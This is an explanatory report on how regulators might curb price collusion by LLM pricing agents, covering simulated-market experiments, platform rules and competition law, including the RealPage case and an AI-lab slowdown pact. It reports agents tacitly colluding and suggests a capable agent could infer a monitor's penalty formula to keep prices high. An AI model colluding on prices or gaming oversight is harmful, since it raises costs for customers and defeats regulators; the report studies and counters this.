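When every software update requires dozens of new tests, a regulator may prefer to leave the programs alone and influence how they behave in the market. It could tell agents not to collude, make high prices unprofitable, or change the market so that colluding gains them less. Unlike a penalty inside the learning rule, such as CURB's, these remedies don't require control over training, which a firm that rents a language model doesn't have.

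### A warning, damages and a new seller

Garra tested one remedy of each kind on sellers run by DeepSeek-V3.1 in the usual two-seller market. The tests used Fish and colleagues' two prompt wordings, the first of which tends to produce higher prices.

The warning told agents, in two sentences added to the prompt, that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. No penalty followed. Under the damages remedy, agents received no warning, but whenever prices stayed high, the simulation deducted a charge from the profit they saw. The third remedy added a seller that drew a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 in each period, whatever the others did.

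| Remedy | Price, first wording | Price index, first wording | Runs above competitive price | Price index, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | −0.04 |
| Damages | 1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | −0.09 |
| Random entrant | 1.325 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | −0.57 |

With only seven runs per condition, the ranking of the warning and the damages is uncertain. Garra's significance tests compare the two wordings under each remedy but don't compare the remedies with each other. Under the warning, even a gap of 0.29 between the wordings was not significant, so the gap of 0.16 between the warning and the damages could well be due to chance. The fall from 0.57 to 0.08 is less likely to be.

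### How the damages work

In each period, the simulated regulator makes four calculations for each seller:

overcharge = (p − 1.473) × q

damages owed = 0.9 × damages owed last period + 0.15 × overcharge

chance of detection = 0.02 + 0.8 × (average price index over 25 periods − 0.2) + 0.5 × (rise in the index since last period)

profit shown to the agent = profit − chance of detection × damages owed

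Any negative overcharge or bracket counts as zero. The chance of detection is zero for the first 24 periods and cannot exceed 1. The agent pays the expected penalty every period instead of a rare large fine, which makes short experiments less noisy.

The table applies the formula to two sellers who hold the same price indefinitely. If both charge 1.925, each overcharges by 0.165 per period, and the damages owed settle at 1.5 times that amount. Multiplying the damages by the 0.66 chance of detection gives a penalty of 0.163.

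| Price charged by both | Profit | Penalty | Profit shown to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.000 | 0.223 |
| 1.56 | 0.258 | 0.001 | 0.257 |
| 1.65 | 0.289 | 0.020 | 0.269 |
| 1.80 | 0.327 | 0.088 | 0.239 |
| 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.163 | 0.174 |

Colluding at the monopoly price no longer pays, but colluding at about 1.65 still does. Two agents that cooperated perfectly would settle at that price, which corresponds to a price index of about 0.4. Garra's agents ended well below that, so the incentives alone don't explain their prices. The agents may have noticed that their profits fell after price rises and lowered their prices more than they needed to. Garra searched their plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had recognised the regulator. A more capable agent might work out the formula and settle at 1.65.

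### Damages and fixed fines

Garra took the idea from *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2005), which studies a cartel that risks detection while it raises its prices. The difference between damages and a fixed fine is easiest to see with a constant chance of detection, where a fixed fine can affect whether sellers collude but not what they charge if they do. Suppose two colluding sellers each expect to lose 0.05 per period to a fixed fine. Each is left with a profit of 0.287 at a price of 1.925 and 0.254 at 1.70, so 1.925 is still the more profitable price. Once the expected fine exceeds 0.115, the amount collusion adds to each seller's profit, the sellers earn more by competing.

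Suppose instead that each seller expects to pay back half of its overcharge. Raising the price then also raises the penalty, and the most profitable joint price falls to about 1.82. If sellers expect to pay back the whole overcharge, they keep only the competitive margin on each sale and make fewer sales, so any increase above 1.473 reduces their profit.

In Harrington's model, a cartel is more likely to be detected the faster its price changes, because customers notice sudden jumps. The cartel therefore raises its price gradually. Once the price has settled, neither the chance of detection nor the size of a fixed fine depends on its level, so with fixed fines alone the cartel ends up charging the same price as it would without antitrust law. Higher damages or a higher chance of detection do lower the long-run price.

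This result depends on what triggers detection. In Garra's formula, a high price level also makes detection more likely, so a fixed fine would have restrained prices too. The experiment doesn't compare the two kinds of penalty.

Damages can also lead a cartel to raise its price if the authority sets the competitive benchmark too low. In the example with half the overcharge, lowering the benchmark from 1.473 to 1.30 raises the cartel's best price from about 1.82 to 1.85. The lower benchmark adds the same charge to every unit sold, and the cartel avoids some of it by selling fewer units at a higher price. Harrington proves that this also happens in the dynamic model. A follow-up paper, *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority* (Harrington, 2004), finds that antitrust laws can make a cartel more stable, which allows it to charge more.

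### Why a random seller lowered prices

A third seller would lower prices even if all the sellers competed. When it enters, the competitive price for the two agents falls from 1.473 to 1.389, which accounts for about a fifth of the drop in price from 1.730 to 1.325.

The entrant also leaves the two agents much less to gain from colluding. It never follows their price increases, so their best joint price is only about 1.56. Perfect collusion would raise their profits by about 12 percent, compared with 51 percent without the entrant.

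A third seller that can join in may have the opposite effect, as it did when Keppo and colleagues added a third language model. They used a different model from Garra's, but the contrast suggests that regulators should consider how an entrant sets its prices as well as how many sellers there are.

The agents also wrote less about price wars when the entrant was present. Garra counts 1,610 sentences about them with no remedy, 670 with damages, 503 with the warning and 160 with the entrant, but the first figure appears to cover 42 runs and the others 14 each. That makes about 38 sentences per run with no remedy, 48 with damages, 36 with the warning and 11 with the entrant, so only the entrant clearly reduced them.

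### Public rules with sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a more elaborate penalty system to discourage firms from dividing a market between them. In their setup, two firms decide how much of two goods to make, and each has lower production costs for a different good.

Before play starts, the system publishes a rulebook that lists every status a firm can have, what moves it from one status to another, and what each status costs. An ordinary program, not a language model, then checks the public results of every round. It looks for firms that change output in step, outputs that stay unusually similar, a good that one firm dominates, and a firm that concentrates on one good. If the signs persist, the firm moves up a ladder:

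1. The firm receives a public warning, which costs nothing.
2. It pays a fine of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and at least $200. The rate rises with repeated violations.
3. It has to leave the market for a few rounds.

A firm earns a credit for two clean rounds, which lowers its fine by one level, so it can gradually return to good standing. Every round, each firm receives a notice of its own status, its rival's status and what it should change. A permanent log records every decision.

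Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with no regulation and with a written ban on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting output. The ban included a warning to firms that their decisions might be monitored. Each condition had 90 runs, spread over three models and the three pairings between them. The researchers graded market division from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| | No regulation | Written ban | Rules with sanctions |
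|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe cases | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average grade, GPT-5 Mini only | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average grade, Grok-4 Fast only | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The sanctions lowered the average grade for every model and pairing, while the ban had no reliable effect. The threat of sanctions alone was rarely enough, and the system intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

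The researchers explain the result with a simple condition. Firms have no reason to collude if

p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion

where p is the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction and S is what the sanction costs. With the demand and costs of the earlier study that this experiment copies, each firm earns about $1,444 per round under competition and $1,800 if the two divide the market perfectly. If p is one half, a sanction must therefore cost at least $711. A 75 percent fine would, and a 35 percent fine would not.

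But the extra profit comes every round, while fines averaged fewer than five per run. In one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028 in fines by round 25, when perfect market division would have earned it nearly $9,000 extra. The fines may therefore not have outweighed the gains, and some of the improvement may have come from the notices firms received every round, with instructions to diversify. No condition used the notices without the fines, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

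### What the grades measure

The grades measure how far firms specialise and how concentrated the market is, not what customers pay. Lin and colleagues, who designed the original market, found that firms often made about 80 units of the good they could produce more cheaply and 5 of the other, which counts as severe market division. But total output of each good is then 85 units, compared with 73 under competition, and the price is $57.50 instead of $63.33, so customers would be better off than under competition.

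Sanctions that push such firms to diversify could therefore raise prices, and would also make each firm produce more of the good that costs it more to make. Total profit fell by 16 percent under the sanctions, but the fines account for some of that. The experiment is good evidence that sanctions can change a pattern of behaviour that a program can recognise, but weaker evidence that they protect customers.

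### Why did a simple instruction work elsewhere?

Keppo and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the failure of the written ban. When they told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the average price that two patient agents charged fell from 2.31 (57 percent above the competitive level) to 1.04 (just above cost).

| Study | Text given to agents | What agents choose | Runs per condition | Result |
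|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garra | Warning about monitoring | Prices | 7 | Price index fell from 0.57 to 0.24 |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Detailed ban | Quantities | 90 | Severe cases fell from 50% to 44% |
| Keppo and colleagues | Short instruction | Prices | 5 | Price fell from 2.31 to 1.04 |

Results vary partly because the models differ. Within a single experiment, the written ban made market division less severe for Grok-4 Fast and more severe for GPT-5 Mini. Lee and Park found similar differences when they gave nine models a prompt that emphasised competition. With the prompt, the price index that GPT-5 exceeded in a quarter of rounds fell from 1.02 to 0.48. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed above the monopoly price in most rounds with or without the prompt's emphasis on competition, and Llama-3.1 8B sold below cost for most of its runs.

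However, the model can't be the whole explanation, because the ban failed with GPT-5 Mini in one of the conflicting studies and the instruction worked with it in the other. The studies also differ in the game, the wording and the measure of success. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so any account of which one matters is conjecture.

The game seems the most likely reason. An agent that sets prices can obey an instruction against collusion by charging less. In the quantity game, the ban required firms to avoid specialising but also to maximise their own profit, and these aims conflict. If a firm's rival makes 80 units of the first good and 5 of the second, the firm earns the most by making 10 of the first and 57.5 of the second, so it would specialise even if it had no wish to collude.

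GPT-5-mini may also default to the textbook case of identical products, where competition pushes the price down to cost. When Keppo and colleagues told two such agents to consider only current profit, with no mention of collusion, the price was again about 1.05. That is not competitive behaviour in this market, because a seller facing a rival at 1.04 could more than triple its profit by charging 1.33. The instruction may have stopped the agents from colluding by making them poor at setting prices.

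### Showing customers the cheaper seller

An online marketplace can influence prices without fines or instructions because it decides which offers customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, study rules that show a seller's product to more customers when the seller cuts its price. They find that such rules can greatly benefit customers even if sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude, and that the marketplace needs little information to use them.

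The simplest version of the rule can fail. Suppose the platform shows only the cheaper of the two sellers and picks one at random if their prices are equal. A seller that undercuts by a cent then wins every customer, which doubles its profit. But a price war now drives the price down to cost, so the punishment for undercutting is also harsher. The sellers' most profitable joint price is about 1.80, and they can sustain it by threatening a price war if δ is at least 0.5, only slightly above the 0.39 needed in the ordinary market. If they sustain it, customers are worse off than under ordinary collusion (0.291 against 0.327 on the earlier measure), because they have lost the choice between two products.

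In this example, collusion survives because the sellers take turns at being shown and so share the profit. A platform could instead let the seller on display keep its place until it raises its price or the other seller undercuts it by at least 0.10. The hidden seller earns nothing, so it has nothing to lose from a price war and every reason to undercut. Taking turns would also reduce the sellers' profit, since each change of places lowers the price by another 0.10. In simulations with learning programs, Johnson and colleagues found that large gains may require rules that take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally. These rules led to low prices because they prevented sellers from rotating customers and dividing the profit.

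Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, object that Johnson and colleagues' rules leave customers with a single seller. They propose hiding only sellers who price above a threshold. If the threshold is just above cost, both sellers price below it and customers can choose between them. Brero and colleagues prove that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium when the market lasts for a known number of periods.

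A threshold like this is in effect a price cap, so it fails when costs rise. Brero and colleagues therefore let the platform learn a threshold that responds to current prices. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Q-learning sellers adapt to the platform's current rule. The platform earns no reward during this phase.
2. The sellers stop learning, and the platform earns a reward equal to the benefit to customers.

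The platform thus learns to judge a rule by how sellers behave after they have adapted to it. In simulations, the learned rules outperformed those of Johnson and colleagues and kept working when costs changed. They also did about as well when the platform could not inspect the sellers' programs and the sellers never stopped learning. These sellers were Q-learners, so the results may not apply to language models, which can reason about the rule. Learning can also produce a bad rule. Brero and colleagues note that when Abada and Lambin trained a regulator to limit collusion in a simulated electricity market, overall welfare ended up lower than under collusion.

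### Who can impose each remedy?

The owner of a pricing agent writes its instructions and usually gains from high prices. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to add an instruction against collusion, and that an authority may be unable to verify that they have added one. A model supplier could add the instruction for all its customers, but those customers could switch to another supplier.

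Damages work on Garra's agents because the simulation deducts them every period from the profit that the agents see. Real penalties usually come years later, and the company that owns the agent pays them. The agent would learn nothing from them unless the company included expected penalties in the profit figures it gives the agent. A marketplace could deduct a charge from each seller's earnings immediately, but it could not make the company report that deduction to its agent.

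A regulator can't create a new seller, but a public company or the marketplace itself could enter. With the other two sellers charging 1.325, Garra's entrant would make a profit of about 0.10 per period if its costs were the same as theirs.

Sivachandran and Paleja note that platform rules require a central platform with power over payoffs or the rules of trade, which many markets lack. Where one exists, it may not want low prices. A platform that takes a percentage of sales would earn about 1 percent more when both sellers charge 1.925 than when both charge 1.473, and about a quarter less with a threshold of 1.05. Johnson and colleagues find designs that benefit both customers and the platform, but a regulator can't assume that their interests agree.

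### Penalties for honest sellers

An automatic penalty can penalize honest sellers if its benchmark is wrong. For example, the two honest sellers with a unit cost of 1.531 have a competitive price of 1.925. If the regulator believes their cost is 1, Garra's formula charges each of them 0.163 per period. Each earns only 0.144, so they would lose money by competing honestly.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose their detection thresholds to keep false alarms rare, and the system refused 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not lasted long enough. But under the rules, a firm gets no relief from fines until market concentration falls below 0.65, on a scale where 1 means that one firm makes all of a good. In their market, two honest firms with unit costs of 30 and 60 for a good would reach 0.83, so a firm fined by mistake under those conditions could get relief only by producing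 less efficiently.

### When prices fall too far

Both the random entrant and the simple instruction pushed prices below the competitive level. With the entrant the error was small, since charging more could have raised each agent's profit by only 1 or 2 percent. But Garra warns that prices below the competitive level may reflect excessive pressure.

The instruction in Keppo and colleagues' experiment had a much larger effect. At a price of 1.04, each seller earns about 0.02 per period, less than a tenth of its competitive profit. Customers gain slightly more than the sellers lose, so the low price seems worthwhile as long as both sellers stay. But a shop also has fixed costs such as rent and wages. If these exceed 0.02 per period and one seller closes, the other's most profitable price is about 1.80. Customers would then have only one product to choose from and be worse off than when the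 two sellers colluded.

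## What does competition law forbid when nobody agreed to anything?

In the United States and the European Union, the main rules against collusion apply to companies that coordinate with one another, for example by agreeing on prices. Two sellers who hold the price at 1.925 through trigger strategies without ever communicating have usually broken no law, although their customers lose as much as they would to a cartel. A court therefore usually cannot order the sellers to pay damages or change their software.

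### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Fixing prices with a competitor is a crime. Individuals face up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, and companies a fine of up to $100 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). When sellers watch one another and arrive at the same high price, lawyers call it conscious parallelism, and the Supreme Court held in 1954 that it doesn't prove a conspiracy by itself. A plaintiff needs further evidence, such as a record of a meeting or conduct that would have made no sense without an agreement.

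In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices". Beneke and Mackenrodt, in *Remedies for algorithmic tacit collusion*, explain that an agreement requires a joint intention, in whatever form the companies express it. A concerted practice is looser but requires some coordination between the companies, later market conduct, and a causal link between the two.

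The Eturas case shows how little coordination can be enough for an infringement. Eturas ran an online booking system for travel agencies. It sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts, and changed its software to reduce larger discounts to 3 percent unless an agency took extra technical steps. The European Court of Justice held that courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in the plan, unless they had distanced themselves from it. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about it. If each agency's own program had learned to stop at 3 percent by watching the others, there would have been no message, and under Beneke and Mackenrodt's account there would probably have been no infringement.

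### An order that no judge could write

When there are only a few sellers, each can hardly avoid thinking about how the others will react. Donald Turner, whose 1962 argument Farrell revived, concluded that a court could not sensibly forbid this. The judge would have to order each seller to set its price as if it did not know how its rivals would respond, and nobody could check whether a manager had obeyed. The judge could set a maximum price instead, but would then have to do a regulator's job of tracking costs and demand for years.

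Software weakens this argument, because a programmer can write the rule that Turner thought a court could not order, which is to choose the price that earns the most this period, given the rival's current price. If two programs following this rule take turns setting prices in the usual market, starting from 1.925, the prices fall to 1.66, 1.55, 1.51 and then 1.49, close to the competitive price of 1.473. An inspector can test whether a program follows the rule. Beneke and Mackenrodt likewise conclude that the old objection to injunctions changes once programmers can, at least in theory, design pricing software to avoid collusive outcomes.

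The order would still forbid legitimate foresight, such as saving stock for the weekend. It would also cover only the program. If a manager can switch the program off whenever a price war seems likely, the court would again have to regulate what the manager thinks.

Beneke and Mackenrodt start from remedies because they see no point in outlawing conduct that no court could correct. They also consider fines, which a firm could build into the reward its program learns from, and suggest that authorities use machine learning themselves to estimate the competitive price. They cite the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, who criticizes the present distinction because high prices do the same harm whether or not the sellers communicated.

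### Harrington's prohibited algorithms

Harrington proposes a narrower change, a ban on pricing algorithms that have certain properties. A firm that used one would break the law even without proof of an agreement. This is possible because a program's strategy is written in its code, whereas courts look for communication partly because they cannot see a human manager's strategy.

Researchers would first have to find out which properties to prohibit:

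1. Let learning programs set prices in many simulated markets, and separate the runs that end in collusion from those that end in competition.
2. Compare the pricing rules the programs learned, and look for properties that are common in the collusive runs and rare in the competitive ones.
3. Repeat the simulations with those properties forbidden, and measure whether prices fall and what useful behaviour disappears.

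An enforcer could then read a firm's code or, if the code is too hard to interpret, feed the program invented price histories and record the prices it sets. The forced price cuts in Tran and Yu are an example of this second test.

Some pricing software already has features that such a list might include. Nazzini and Henderson, in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"*, describe a product whose "sleep mode" can return a seller's price to a preset maximum overnight to try to end price wars with rivals' programs. A seller that turns this on by itself has made no agreement with its rivals. Under Harrington's approach, an authority could test in simulation whether the feature keeps prices high and ban it if it does.

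### Proof, error and lost efficiency

A property that separates collusion from competition well in a laboratory can still lead to many wrong verdicts. Suppose 90 percent of colluding programs have it, only 5 percent of honest ones do, and one program in ten colludes. Of 1,000 programs, 90 colluding and 45 honest ones would have the property, so a third of the verdicts against firms would be wrong. Harrington's third step would reveal some of these errors in advance, but only if the simulated markets resemble real ones. The list would also miss programs that charge high prices without punishing price cuts, as one learning method did in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*.

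Nazzini and Henderson stress that there is little research on pricing programs in real markets. They note that these programs respond quickly to changes in demand, which can reduce waste of perishable stock, and warn that blanket bans may do more harm than good. Even software that helps sellers collude may not hurt customers overall. They discuss a model by O'Connor and Wilson in which better data on demand help a cartel tell a slump from a member's secret price cut, but also let members see when cheating would be most profitable, so the effect on customers is unclear.

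These are good reasons not to ban pricing algorithms altogether, but they are weaker objections to Harrington's proposal, which would let a program forecast demand and manage stock as long as it lacked the prohibited properties.

Firms may also adapt to whatever enforcers look for. In 2013 the regulator of Alberta's electricity market suspected producers of marking their anonymous bids with patterns in the digits so that rivals could recognise them. A machine-learning program could identify the bidder 86 percent of the time on average. After the regulator's report, the obvious patterns disappeared and the program's accuracy fell, but within three months it was back at 82 percent. The producers may have found subtler signals, or they may have had recognisable bidding habits. Learning agents raise the same difficulty, because their prices can also act as signals even if neither the agents nor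 their owners intended them to.

### When rivals share software and data

Most legal action so far concerns firms that use the same software. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued the company in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data on rents and occupancy, which it used to advise all of them. Courts can treat this as an ordinary conspiracy carried out through a supplier, so enforcers don't need a new theory of machine behaviour.

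In November 2025 the department proposed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Under its terms, RealPage:

- may not use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent
- may train its models only on confidential data that are at least 12 months old
- may not use those data to model differences between areas smaller than a state
- must remove or redesign features that held back rent cuts or aligned rents between competitors
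- must accept a monitor appointed by the court

The decree mostly restricts what goes into the program, though its rule on features comes close to Harrington's idea of prohibiting a property of the algorithm. The decree doesn't stop landlords from reading advertised rents, or a program from learning to respond to them.

Renters brought their own class action. The settlement fund is $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing but have agreed to change their business practices, and the court has not decided who was right. A federal judge has since given the settlement final approval, but a legal expert quoted by Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, says this is not necessarily the final word on algorithmic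 pricing. Blackstone's subsidiary LivCor separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). A group of state attorneys general is still pursuing RealPage and three landlords.

Two appeals court decisions on hotels help to locate the boundary. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The plaintiffs based their appeal on the hotels' separate licences for the same software, and that software did not pass one hotel's confidential data to another. In July 2026 the Third Circuit let a case against Atlantic City hotels go ahead. According to Morrison Foerster, the court found it sufficient to allege that the hotels gave current confidential data on prices and occupancy to a common platform, knew that their competitors were doing the same, and followed the platform's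 recommendations at a very high rate. The court did not decide whether the hotels had broken the law.

| Arrangement | What connects the sellers | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers agree to let one program set their prices | An agreement | Illegal |
| Sellers pool confidential data, know that rivals do too, and follow the advice | Data and a common adviser | A court may infer an agreement |
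| Sellers buy the same program separately and pool no data | A supplier | Usually lawful without further evidence |
| Each seller's own agent learns from public prices | Only the market | Usually lawful |

Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, has advised companies to find out what data their pricing tools use, where the results go, and whether the tools pool competitors' confidential information. A firm whose Q-learner uses only public prices could follow all of this advice and still collude in Harrington's sense, as the programs of Calvano and colleagues did.

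### New statutes on pricing algorithms

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 1, 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The data need not be confidential. The law bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy and bans coercing another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The law also makes cases easier to start, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. But it doesn't make high prices illegal when nobody conspired or coerced anyone.

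New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only rented homes. It applies to software that collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, analyses it, and recommends rents or other terms. Both the supplier and a landlord who follows its recommendations can be liable if they act knowingly or recklessly. The law can apply even if the landlords never met, but it doesn't cover a program that one landlord builds and feeds with its own records.

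The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar reintroduced in January 2025, would ban using competitors' confidential data to run or train a pricing algorithm. It would also presume an agreement when competitors share such data through an algorithm to raise prices, and let enforcers audit pricing algorithms. The bill will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

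All three measures deal mainly with shared software or shared data. It may be unclear whether language models belong in that category. In its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) on AI agents, the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the global market in May 2026. Many competing shops are therefore likely to rent their agents from the same supplier. If two of them give the same model each other's advertised prices and ask what to charge, the model arguably fits California's definition of a common pricing algorithm. A plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

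### Powers that don't depend on an offence

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is responsible for what a pricing algorithm under its control does, much as it is for an employee's actions, and can't escape that responsibility by blaming the algorithm. The guidelines don't settle what counts as coordination when two algorithms have only reacted to each other's prices.

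European authorities have some tools that require no proof of an offence, and Beneke and Mackenrodt describe three. The UK authority can investigate a whole market and impose remedies on every company in it. Merger authorities can require the merging companies to sell parts of the business, which may leave the remaining firms less alike and make tacit collusion harder. In Germany, the authority found high petrol prices but could not prove an infringement, so a new law required petrol stations to report their price changes. Since 2023, the German authority has also been able to order remedies after an inquiry if it finds a serious and lasting failure of competition.

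These powers suit learning agents better than trying to prove guilt does, because the authority examines how the market works rather than what anyone intended. It could order random delays in repricing or an audit of every seller's program, which would cost an honest seller money but wouldn't brand it a cartel member. But a remedy could backfire. For example, publishing petrol prices helps drivers find the cheapest station, but it can also help stations spot a rival's price cut.

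### Can competitors agree to slow down?

A ban on agreements can also prohibit restraint that outsiders might welcome. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, which needed nobody else's consent. Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support.

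*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said two days later that the company would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, a colleague of his confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance, and they use the talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Their complaint cites no secret documents and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

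The rule on parallel conduct might have protected the companies if each had slowed down after watching the others, without discussing it. Competition law therefore makes it safer for rivals to hold back silently than to agree openly, even though outsiders can check an open agreement more easily. A joint limit also needs inspections and a shared definition of a breach, which rivals can hardly arrange without talking.

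Supporters of an exemption can argue that a company which slows down alone may lose customers to less careful rivals. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. Critics distrust coordination for the same reason, because an agreement that protects each company from losing customers when it slows down also reduces competition among them, and the subscribers who pay for better models had no part in the agreement.

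Companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest another structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The idea has support in Congress, where senators tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold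 (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One conceded that without an exemption, legal risk might deter useful cooperation. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. An agreement to develop AI more slowly has a similar problem, since its purpose is to reduce competition over speed. Sharing incident reports or safety tests restricts competition much less, so it is easier to defend under existing law.

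In Europe, companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for the exception in Article 101(3). The agreement must improve production or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. A slowdown does not easily meet the first condition, although its supporters could argue that safer models are better products.

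Legislation would avoid much of the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law with speed limits and rules on pacing. Such a law would bind each company separately, so rivals would not have to agree on anything, and the public would have a say, through the legislature, in how much progress to give up. But it would take longer to arrange than a deal between four companies, and a national law would not bind foreign competitors.
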